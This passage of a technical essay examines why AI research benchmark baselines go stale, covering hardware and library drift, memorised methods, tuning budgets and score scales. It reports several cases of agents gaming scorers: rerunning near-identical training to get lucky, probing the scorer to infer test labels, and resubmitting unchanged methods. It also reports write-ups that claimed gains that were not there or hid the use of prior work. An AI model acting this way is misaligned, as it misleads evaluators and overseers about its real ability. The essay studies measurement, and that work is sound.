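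Eight agents appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which order 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. The GPT-5 agent is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. Some of these differences come from the tasks, but the number of pairs ordered differently fell to 6 when Chen and colleagues scored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule.

The harmonic mean also gives a single unstable reference too much influence. For one agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the 498 tasks carried 33.6% of the weight in the SWE-fficiency score. If that task's reference lost a fifth of its speedup on a different machine and nothing else changed, the agent's ratio on the task would rise by a quarter and its overall score by about 7%.

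New chips also bring features that an older baseline doesn't use. The H100 can do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers (FP8) at about twice the rate of 16-bit numbers. The A100 has no FP8 circuits, and the speedrun's original script used 16-bit numbers even on H100s. Entrants later converted the model to FP8 piece by piece. The two steps in which FP8 was essentially the only change saved 0.6% and 1.0%, according to the record history in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). A step that moved most of the remaining large calculations to FP8 saved 8.1%, but it also shrank part of the model and combined several operations into one kernel, so the saving can't all be attributed to FP8.

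Some of these gains arrive long after the chip is released. FlashAttention is a fast kernel for attention, the operation by which a language model relates words to one another. Ouyang and colleagues note that adapting it to the H100's generation of GPUs took two years from their release. After the adapted version became available as a package, a speedrun entry that used it, along with a limit on document length and a new schedule, cut the record from 168.7 to 163.9 seconds. An agent can use the same package by adding an import statement. FP8 takes a bit more work, because the agent has to run experiments to find out which calculations still work at the lower precision.

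Faster hardware can also limit the speedup that a benchmark can measure. On an H100, dozens of the original KernelBench tasks finished in a few microseconds, and the fixed overhead of launching a kernel made up much of the measured time. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 13 microseconds. If 5 of those were launch overhead, a kernel that did the remaining work four times as fast would take 7 microseconds, for a measured speedup of 1.86, and no kernel could exceed 2.6. The maintainers enlarged the inputs until this task took 6.97 milliseconds, about 530 times as long, and aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds on every task in the first two levels. Live timing would not have solved this problem, because both measurements would include the launch overhead.

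To detect hardware staleness, the designer can run the starting code and the reference solution several times on the agent's machine. If the starting code no longer scores 1, the stored time is wrong for that machine. If the gap between the two is about the size of the variation between runs, the task no longer measures much. A profiler, which records what the chip is doing, will show whether the baseline uses the chip's fastest circuits and how much time it spends launching kernels.

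### Known techniques

The best record of how quickly methods overtake a baseline is the NanoGPT speedrun, because every entrant has to reach the same loss on eight H100s. The first record, set in May 2024, was 45 minutes. Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds in October 2026, about 400 times as fast. The table shows some of the main steps, along with every improvement that the lists of records credit only to a PyTorch upgrade.

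| Change | Record before | Record after |
|---|---|---|
| Modern architecture, tuned learning rate | 45 min | 31.4 min |
| New optimizer, Muon | 31.4 min | 24.9 min |
| **PyTorch 2.4.1 to 2.5.0** | 13.1 min | 12.0 min |
| Shortcuts between layers and other tweaks | 10.8 min | 8.2 min |
| **Development version of PyTorch 2.9** | 178 s | 173.8 s |
| Table of word-pair embeddings | 104.9 s | 99.3 s |
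| **PyTorch 2.10** | 96.78 s | 95.7 s |
| Cheaper loss calculation, larger lookup table, fewer layers and other changes | 67.56 s | 39.9 s |
| Hints from a table of word sequences | 39.9 s | 6.7 s |

The optimizer, in the second row, is the rule by which training adjusts the model's parameters after each step.

A library upgrade can also slow a script down. The official time for the competition's 21st record was originally 176 seconds. With no change to the script, it rose to 179.8 seconds under a new timing procedure and to 180.8 seconds on the latest PyTorch.

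Across the lists, which cover May to November 2024 and January 2025 onward, the upgrade-only entries, including the slower one, multiply to a speedup of 1.12×, while all the entries together multiply to about 200×. The 1.12× figure understates what libraries contributed, because entries such as the FlashAttention one relied on new packages without being pure upgrades. Still, most of the gain must have come from elsewhere. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a LessWrong post, used AI coding tools to estimate how much computation each record used. The reductions in computation closely tracked the reductions in time, and better use of the hardware and lower-precision arithmetic seemed to play a minor part. These estimates are rough, but they fit the record lists.

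The latest record uses the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text showing which token most often follows each short sequence. The model receives the most likely continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that occur only a few times in that text, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, the record model had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Brunborg says most of the gain came from more ordinary phrases.

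Suppose a designer had built a task in January 2025 from two consecutive records, with the 214.2-second script as the starting solution and the 204-second script as the reference. A submission that copied the October 2026 record would have a normalised score of (6.7 − 214.2)/(204 − 214.2), or about 20. If the task instead used the 13.1-minute and 12.0-minute records, from before and after the first PyTorch upgrade in the table, an agent could earn the full score of 1 by installing a newer version of PyTorch.

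How much an agent can gain from these improvements depends on the task's rules. The step-counting task in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* forbids changes to the architecture and doesn't reward faster steps, so a better optimizer would help there, but the hints and FP8 would not.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers a version of the competition that focuses on optimizers and counts training steps. The AI company tested 18 models in 153 autonomous runs and scored each by how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record it closed. The published scores imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. Claude Fable 5 had the best result, 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap. GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. If people then lowered the record to 2,500 steps, the same Fable 5 result would close 71% of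 the gap.

Prime Intellect found that the agents were good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Such an agent benefits when public methods move ahead of a fixed baseline, because it is best at combining published improvements. That work is useful, but a designer who wants to reward discovery would be rewarding the combination of known methods instead.

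The speed of change is hard to predict. The speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling 20% in three months, according to *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months*. The trend is steadier over longer periods. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who wrote the speedrun's original script, estimated that training a model at the level of the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in early 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a fall of about 2.5× a year, which reflects both better methods and cheaper hardware. At that rate, a baseline set in dollars would be about six times too high after two years.

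Rerunning the old script can reveal library and hardware drift, but not progress in techniques, because better techniques elsewhere don't change how long the script takes. To detect that progress, the designer has to follow the public work and run the best permitted method through the task's own scorer. If that method beats the reference solution by a wide margin, the reference has fallen behind. This check takes real effort and may need repeating after a burst of progress like the one in mid-2025.

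### Methods the model remembers

An agent can use a published method without internet access, because a model trained on text and code from after the method appeared may remember it. A high score may then reflect recall rather than the ability to devise the method, even though the task, baseline and reference solution haven't changed.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an evaluation in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, encountered this problem. Each agent had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model after its initial training on text. The agent started from a strong existing method and had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, with no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from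 its own earlier mistakes. On a normalised scale, the starting method scores 0 and SDPO scores 1.

Two of the models had never seen the SDPO paper. GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% at similar running times. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one. Both models repeated near-identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better result. Owen and Bye excluded those gains, but an automatic scorer that kept the best run would have counted them.

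By the time Epoch AI finished the write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Claude Fable 5.1 also started to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. None of the models matched the original result. Epoch AI then gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still did not match the result.

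Remembering a method is not enough to reproduce it, so the score still has some meaning after the method has entered the training data. It measures how well an agent can implement a known idea, which is a different skill from coming up with it. The comparison between older and newer models doesn't show exactly how much recall helped, because the newer ones may also be better researchers. Testing one model with and without the paper isolates the effect of recall better, though the full text probably helps a model more than a partial memory would.

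The same question applies to the software benchmarks that Chen and colleagues studied. Among ten publicly submitted agents, at least one matched or beat the reference on 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose references had held up on all four machines. Those references come from the public history of well-known projects, and a model could have seen them during training. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the agents worked out the optimisations or remembered them.

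Recall is the hardest kind of staleness to detect, because the scorer and the submitted code can both look normal. A designer can start by checking dates, since a model can't have memorised a method that first appeared after its training data ends. For models with later training data, the designer can ask about the method in a separate session without the task, although a model may fail to describe a method that it would still use.

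An agent's working log can contain relevant information that its report leaves out. GPT-6 Astra's write-up did not include any mention of SDPO or other earlier work behind its method, but its log shows that it searched the starting code for the string "SDPO" during the task.

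## How the designer's tuning effort sets the ceiling

A baseline can be too easy to beat even if no library, chip or published method changes after its release. The designer tries some settings and ideas, keeps the best, and moves on to the next task. If the reward is a threshold or a normalised score capped at 1, the designer's best result becomes the ceiling. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments may beat that result without being any better at research than the designer.

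### The best of *n* attempts

Suppose the designer makes $n$ attempts at a task and fixes the best one as the baseline. The agent makes $m$ attempts and submits its best. Assume that every attempt, whoever makes it, is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution of results, so that no two attempts tie. Each of the $m + n$ attempts then has the same chance of being the best overall, and the agent made $m$ of them. Therefore

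$$P(\text{agent beats baseline}) = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

If the designer made 10 attempts and the agent makes 990, the agent wins 99% of the time, even though we assume the two are equally skilled. The shape of the distribution makes no difference. The table gives the agent's chance of winning for other numbers of attempts.

| Designer's attempts | Agent makes 10 | Agent makes 90 | Agent makes 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
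| 10 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 90 | 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 990 | 1% | 8% | 50% |

These are averages over many tasks. On any one task the designer has already drawn the baseline, and the agent's chance depends on how lucky that draw was. If a fraction $u$ of possible attempts fall short of the baseline, all $m$ agent attempts fall short with probability $u^m$, so the agent wins with probability $1 - u^m$. For the best of $n$ draws, $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging over it gives the same result as before:

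$$\int_0^1 (1-u^m)\, n u^{n-1}\, du = 1 - \frac{n}{m+n} = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

A designer with ten attempts has about a 1% chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand result. Even if the baseline were at exactly that level, an agent with 990 attempts would have a 63% chance of beating it.

The odds matter for training because one scored attempt by an agent often contains many experiments. Suppose the designer ran ten experiments and each of the eight attempts in a GRPO group runs 90. Each attempt then passes 90% of the time on average. Because all eight face the same baseline, they tend to pass or fail together, and all eight pass on about 75% of tasks. On those tasks, a threshold reward is the same for every attempt, so the model learns nothing from it.

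The formula holds even if the attempts are identical and only the measurement varies. If an agent reruns the designer's code 990 times, its best result has a 99% chance of beating the best of the designer's ten runs. Two models in Epoch AI's InnovationEval did something close to this when they repeated near-identical training runs. Scoring the chosen submission on a fresh run removes this advantage, but not the advantage of having tried more ideas.

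Real attempts are rarely independent draws from a shared distribution. A good agent learns from its failures, so its later attempts are better than its earlier ones. A simple way to model this is to treat each agent attempt as equal to the best of $c$ designer attempts. If the agent makes $m$ attempts and the designer makes $n$, the agent's chance of winning is then $cm/(cm+n)$, which is 75% with equal budgets and $c = 3$. The formula also works for an agent that is worse than the designer. With $c = 1/5$, an agent's 990 attempts count as only 198, but it still wins 95% of the time against a designer who makes ten.

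Repetition instead lowers the agent's chance of beating the designer. If the agent's 990 attempts are variations on 30 ideas, and the variations hardly affect the results, its effective budget is closer to 30 and its chance against ten designer attempts is 75%. The formula doesn't apply if the agent and the designer are searching different spaces. A designer who only adjusts settings can't catch up with an agent that finds a better algorithm, and an agent that never finds the designer's key idea may lose however often it tries.

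### How much a bigger budget buys

The chance of winning doesn't show how much better the winner is. For that we need the expected best result at each budget, which Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report as a curve. Let $V$ be the result of one randomly chosen attempt and $V_n^*$ the best of $n$. The best result is at most $v$ only if all $n$ results are, so

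$$P(V_n^* \le v) = P(V \le v)^n$$

and the expected best follows from this distribution.

If each attempt to speed up the training script that starts at 100 minutes saves between 0 and 60 minutes, with every amount equally likely, the expected best saving after $n$ attempts is $60n/(n+1)$ minutes. On average, the designer's best of ten attempts would save 54.5 minutes and the agent's best of 990 would save 59.9, giving running times of 45.5 and 40.1 minutes. The agent would almost certainly pass a threshold set at the designer's time, but the gain would be small, since its normalised score with that time as the reference is only about 1.10.

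The result is very different if large improvements are rare but have no fixed limit. If improvements follow an exponential distribution, the expected best of $n$ attempts is the average improvement times $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n$. An agent with 990 attempts would expect about 2.6 times the improvement that the designer found in ten. A low tuning budget therefore weakens the baseline most on tasks with a long tail of good ideas, which are also the tasks a designer would most like an agent to explore.

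The tuning budget can even decide which method becomes the baseline. Dodge and colleagues used logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a convolutional neural network to sort sentences into five grades of sentiment, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy at budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network was better beyond that. A designer who stopped at eight trials would probably have chosen logistic regression, which had less room to improve.

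Whether people or agents do better can also depend on how much time they have. METR compared 71 attempts by 61 machine-learning experts with agents based on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. The agents did better when everyone had two hours per task, but the experts gained more from additional time. How hard a human solution is for agents like these to beat therefore depends on how many hours went into it.

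A designer can estimate the expected-best curve from trials already run. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. But when Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. A more serious limit for baselines is that the curve stops at the designer's budget. If the designer ran ten trials, the curve can show that results were still improving at the tenth, but not what the 990th would have produced.

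### Optimizers against a tuned baseline

The best evidence of how much an ordinary baseline can be improved comes from human research on optimizers. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for training language models, so inventors of new optimizers usually compare them with it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten new optimizers, eight with a claimed speedup of 2×. It then tests AdamW and ten alternatives under equal conditions, with much more tuning than usual.

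For each optimizer, they tuned one setting at a time, trying a grid of values while holding the other settings fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no single change helped. They ran the full search for six combinations of model size and amount of data, searched only the most sensitive settings for six more, and extrapolated from those twelve to models with 1.2 billion parameters. They calculated speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss divided by the amount the other optimizer had used.

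Several of the earlier comparisons took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a model from 2020. For a model with 100 million parameters, Wen, Hall and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) made training with that recipe up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Speedup over tuned AdamW |
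|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× below 520 million parameters, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× below 520 million parameters, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Mars | 2× | under 1.2× on average |
| Cautious | 2× | under 1.2× on average |
| Sophia | 2× | not significant below 500 million parameters |

No optimizer exceeded 1.4× in any of the main tests. Soap came closest to its original claim, and its inventors were among the few who had run a separate search for the baseline's settings.

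We can split a claimed speedup in the same way as the drift in a stale baseline:

$$\frac{T_{\text{untuned}}}{T_{\text{new}}} = \frac{T_{\text{untuned}}}{T_{\text{tuned}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{tuned}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

If a new optimizer is 1.3 times as fast as a tuned baseline but looks twice as fast against an untuned one, tuning would make that baseline about 1.5 times as fast. An agent could get that 1.5× speedup by sweeping the learning rate. The new optimizer's advantage also shrinks with model size. With AdamW tuned throughout, it fell from about 1.3× to 1.1× as the models got bigger, so a speedup measured on a small model can overstate the method's speedup on a large one.

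Tuning can also go wrong when designers put effort into it. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, and the best learning rate under that flaw was much lower than the best one for shuffled data. Even careful teams can disagree. In a concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues, Mars outperformed Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues found the reverse, and they trace most of the difference to the number of tokens processed per update, which depends partly on the hardware available. A baseline that is well tuned for one set-up may therefore not be well tuned for another.

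These researchers' claims depended on the baseline, and reviewers could object to it. A designer who has to build a hundred tasks has less time for each and less reason to look for a better learning rate.

### Seven days against 800 hours

In April 2026 Anthropic published a comparison in which agents beat a human-tuned baseline by a very wide margin. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from the error-prone labels of a weaker one. It stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score, called the performance gap recovered, is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker model and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels.

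In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set a human baseline by having two team members spend seven days tuning four published methods on the task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. The best method scored 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code. They reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours and cost about $18,000.

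Both anchors of the scale come from models, so the scale doesn't depend on the human effort. If the designers had used the human result as the upper anchor and capped the score there, every agent method that scored from 0.23 to 0.97 would have scored 1.

The agents' win is, by itself, weak evidence of better research, because a larger tuning budget could explain it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the human effort in days, so any conversion to hours is a guess. If both people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. If we treat hours as attempts, the formula gives the agents an 88% chance of winning with no advantage in skill. The agents also began with the human team's code for all four methods, so they were building on that team's week of work rather than repeating it.

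The size of the win is harder to attribute to hours alone. A second team of nine agents worked without assigned starting directions and soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team still reached almost three times the human baseline, which puts it a little below 0.69. Giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction, such as reweighting the data, accounted for the rest of the gain to 0.97. In the formula, this variety raised the number of attempts that counted as separate draws. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work.

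The agents could also invent and combine methods freely, while the people tuned four existing ones. One of the agents' designs, which scored 0.93, combined the answers of 16 versions of the model trained from different random seeds. Seven more days of tuning the original four methods might never have produced that design.

The agents also had the advantage of submitting predictions to the scorer as often as they liked, which would inflate any score. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. One worked out correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. Anthropic detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tests, but repeated scoring on the same data still favours whoever submits most.

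Tests on other data give some idea of how much of the gain was real. The researchers took the best method from the chat task and allowed changes only to its settings. It scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was about twice as good as the human baseline for code. A method that was merely lucky on the chat data would not have scored this well on both. The second method they tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code.

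The gains did not carry over to a production model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They tried only one idea and one simple way of extracting the strong model's judgements, and they suspect that their set-up was at fault. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data. We would expect this from a very large search against one score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that people chose the problem and created the scoring rules, so the 800 hours leave out part of the work.

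The study doesn't show how much of the contrast comes from budget and how much from skill, because the two researchers didn't get another 700 hours. Budgets were no closer to equal in an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. Teams of five agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each kind. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, with no chance to test and revise it.

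For deception, the agents' best method out of more than 150 attempts closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, averaged over several runs, while the ideas of six researchers, with one attempt each, closed 20% on average. When Anthropic compared the best agent method with the best human one, the agents' lead was only 20%. With 150 attempts against six, the formula gives the side with more attempts a 96% chance of winning even if its attempts were no better.

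The agents took only six hours on average to pass the best human ideas, but unlike the people, they got a score after every attempt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner treat the result more as a case for dividing the work, with agents finding promising methods and people refining them, than as a direct comparison. Their monitoring also caught agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that another draw would score higher by chance.

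### When one reproduction sets the bar

In RSI-Forge, the baseline is a single agent's reimplementation of a published method. Wang and colleagues gave four models up to three hours on each of 120 tasks, in three sessions, with code and notes carried over between sessions. At least one model beat the baseline on 68 tasks (57%).

If each model's three sessions count as one attempt, the reproduction counts as another, and every attempt is equally likely to be the best, a single model should win on half of the 120 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol won on 65, Claude Opus 5 on 63 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 54, all near the predicted 60, while Claude Haiku 4.5 won on 24. By the same reasoning, the four models together should win on 80% of tasks, or 96. They won on 68, only three more than the best model alone, so their attempts were far from independent. All four models failed on the other 52 tasks.

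The baseline's position on the scale seems to explain part of this. The reproduced method had a median normalised score of 0.46 where at least one model beat it and 0.76 where none did. This is what we would expect if the reproductions vary in quality and models beat the weaker ones first, though easier targets could produce some of the same pattern.

On the weather-estimation task, the reproduced method scores 0.629 on a scale that runs from 0 at the starting solution's error of 1.786 to 1 at the target's error of 1.156. Capping scores at the reproduced method would hide the remaining 37% of the range. Agents with errors of 1.35 and 1.20 would both score 0.629, whereas the full scale gives them 0.69 and 0.93. The 37% is an upper estimate of the loss, because RSI-Forge's targets may not be attainable. On a task with the median baseline score of 0.46, the cap would hide 54% of the range.

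More tuning by the designer would raise such a ceiling, but on some tasks little improvement remains after the first good idea. Wang and colleagues asked experts in each field to rate 90 tasks on nine qualities. Resistance to exhaustion by a single idea got the lowest average, 3.09 on a scale where 1 means that one change covers most of the available range and 5 means that progress needs several independent ideas. One expert gave the lowest rating to a task on which a supplied search method had covered about 69% of the range in roughly five minutes of processor time. For a task like that, the number of attempts the designer made matters little, as long as one of them was the right one.

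The models' progress fits the experts' concern. Claude Opus 5's median score rose from 0.754 after its first session to 0.791 after its second, but only to 0.800 after its third. Wang and colleagues point out that the models' own limits could also explain why the scores flattened. They found that 95% of the sessions that beat a baseline involved more than adjusting parameters, which counts against the idea that agents win only by tuning. However, a model classified the sessions, and no person checked its labels.

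Baselines that come from years of published work can be much harder to beat. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took the code of five papers that major conferences had singled out, removed each paper's new method, and left the older methods as baselines. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times, in runs of up to 24 hours, and beat the baselines in 1 of the 15 runs.

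The tuning budget behind those baselines includes the work of everyone who had tried to improve on them, so $n$ is large. The agent's $m$ was small, and it wasted many of its attempts through poor planning and lost time, completing only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. GPT-5 is also older than the strongest models Wang and colleagues tested. Yet the one successful run also beat the paper's withheld method. A ceiling set at that method would have cut off the most interesting result in the study.

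### Giving the baseline the agent's budget

In AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues run the repository's own code on the same hardware and under the same twelve-hour limit as a submission. But the agent also has four hours to explore before that final run, while nobody spends four hours adapting the repository's settings to the GPU, time limit and metric. The original programmers tuned their code for other conditions, and how much they tuned it varies by repository.

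Some of the agents' gains seem to come from this difference. Chi and colleagues sorted 263 submissions by what the agent changed. In 141, the agent left the learning procedure alone and adjusted things like training length, settings or which saved model to keep. These submissions averaged 0.126 on a scale where the repository's own code scores 0.1. The other 122 changed how the model learns and averaged 0.226. Stronger agents changed the learning procedure more often, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of that change alone.

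A baseline can also have the same time limit as the agents and use much less of it. Two of the ten baselines do no training. One removes 70% of a language model's weights in a single pass, which leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4. Agents were free to add training afterwards, and one submission brought the perplexity down to about 13 that way. The baseline had the same twelve hours, but its code had no way to use the remaining time. The other baseline averages 72 image models. While testing alternatives, one agent found something a designer could have discovered in an afternoon, that the best single model was more accurate than the average of all 72 (69.35% against 68.80%).

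The ten baselines therefore vary widely in strength. Chi and colleagues tested 29 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Of these, 27 beat the pruning baseline, but only two beat the baseline for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, even though both baselines score exactly 0.1.

A closer match would give the baseline its own four hours of exploration, for instance with an automatic search over the original code's settings on the same GPU. By the formula, an agent that searched no better than this program would then win only half the time, so a clearly higher rate would be evidence that the agent's advantage came from more than exploration time. This could be a demanding test, since Chi and colleagues cite a study in which an agent's edits to a training script behaved much like a search over settings and did worse than two classical search algorithms.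 The extra search roughly doubles the exploration time for the first agent tested, but every later agent can be compared with the same tuned baseline.

Even this would equalise only the search over settings. In one AI4AI-Bench task, a language model learns to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and the repository's reinforcement-learning code brings it to a 17% success rate. Five of the 29 combinations reached 100%. Their agents generated puzzles with optimal solutions and trained the model to copy the moves, instead of starting with trial and error. A search over the settings of the original code would never have found this method, however long it ran.

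## What scores show once agents pass the reference

On many research tasks, agents now beat every human result produced for comparison. A score with no upper limit can still show which agent did better, but the extra points are harder to interpret because nobody has measured how much human work they represent. The designer also has to choose a scale for those points, and two reasonable scales can rank the same agents differently.

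### Anthropic's research suite

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic tested its leading models on a set of automated AI research tasks to rule out the risk that they could speed up AI research significantly. A model that failed the tasks probably lacked the skills to do so. Thresholds convert results into the hours a skilled person would need to match them. The table shows five of the tasks, with results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April.

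| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speedup | 252× | 190× | 399× | 4× = 1 hour, 200× = 8 hours, 300× = 40 hours |
| Training a small language model, average speedup | 16.5× | 34× | 52× | 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Time-series forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Control of a four-legged robot, highest score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 = 4 hours |
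| New compiler, complex tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

Anthropic left out other tasks with scores between 0 and 1 because they no longer separated recent models. The open-ended tasks, whose scores had no ceiling, still separated them, but Anthropic stopped relying on those too. Mythos Preview had passed the highest human threshold on nearly every task, so Anthropic could no longer use the suite to answer its original question of whether a model fell short.

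The kernel thresholds show that a large speedup reveals little about human effort. Going from one hour of human work to eight raises the speedup from 4× to 200×, a factor of 50. The next 32 hours raise it only to 300×, a factor of 1.5. There is no threshold above 300×, so we don't know whether 399× would take another week of skilled work or another year. Someone who found the right trick might even reach it in an afternoon.

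The multiple also depends on the program that runs the model. Opus 4.6 reached 190× with Anthropic's standard agent program and 427× with an experimental one, which is more than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard program.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic cautions that the speedup on the training task depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so readers should compare models with each other and with people instead of relying on the multiple. If the designer had left in one more inefficiency that doubled the starting time, and everyone had fixed it, Mythos Preview's 52× would have been 104× and the human 4× would have been 8×. The model's speedup would still have been 13 times the person's.

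Comparisons between models are safer, but only if the measurements are sound. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, also from June, Anthropic reported a bug in every earlier run of the training task. The running time depends partly on the virtual machine's processor type, which nobody had held constant. Anthropic repeated the test on a single processor type, with about 30 trials per model.

| Model | Earlier published speedup | Speedup on a fixed processor |
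|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1× | 30.8× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3× | 35.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8× | 50.7× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4× | 60.8× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.6× |

(The June card gives earlier values of 30.1× for Opus 4.6 and 42.4× for Mythos Preview, whereas the April card has 34× and 52×.)

The correction put Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Opus 4.6, reversing the published order. It also reduced the apparent improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 from a factor of 1.64 to 1.14. Every speedup in the table, published or corrected, is far above the human threshold of 4×, so the correction would not have changed a pass/fail score. Such errors matter on an open-ended scale because people treat differences above the threshold as meaningful.

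Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.6×, well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. Because the task has no natural end, the average score also reflects how long a model keeps working.

By September Anthropic had stopped running the suite. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 instead reports results on CoBench, in which a model is given Anthropic's code, logs and messages as they were at a past date and has to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Another model grades the diagnosis. Anthropic expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85%. The new test again has an upper limit, but recent models still score below 85%.

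In an assessment included in the same card, METR found Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plenty of feedback. It was markedly better than Claude Fable 5 at a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument. Removing the upper limit from a speedup score therefore leaves room to measure further progress where agents are already strongest, but doesn't help with the kinds of research that are hard to score.

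### One result on three scales

METR used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to compare agents with 61 human experts. Scores are normalised so that the human reference solution gets 1, and they can exceed 1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro.

On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47. The human reference solution took 94 seconds. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human-normalised baseline score, but there are other ways to score it. The table applies three scales to this result and to a hypothetical script twice as fast as Gemini's.

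| Scale | Formula for a time of *t* seconds | Score at 47 s | Score at 23.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (300 − *t*)/(300 − 94) | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| Logarithmic | log(300/*t*)/log(300/94) | 1.60 | 2.19 |
| Ratio to the reference | 94/*t* | 2.0 | 4.0 |

All three scales give the reference solution a score of 1 and differ only above and below it. The linear scale measures seconds saved. The reference saved 206 of the 300 seconds and Gemini saved 253, which is 23% more. Even a script that took no time would score only 1.46. On the logarithmic scale, each doubling of speed adds the same amount to the score. The reference is 3.19 times as fast as the starting script and Gemini's version is 6.38 times as fast, which is one more doubling. The ratio to the reference doesn't use the starting script as its zero point, so that script scores 0.31 instead of 0.

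This choice affects any average over several tasks. If the average covered five tasks, scoring this one at 2.0 instead of 1.23 would raise it by 0.15, about two-thirds of the reported improvement from 1.04 to 1.27.

Scores above 1 help Google DeepMind watch for the point where models might greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Its alert threshold is above the human reference, so a scale capped at the reference could not show whether a model had reached it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was still below the threshold.

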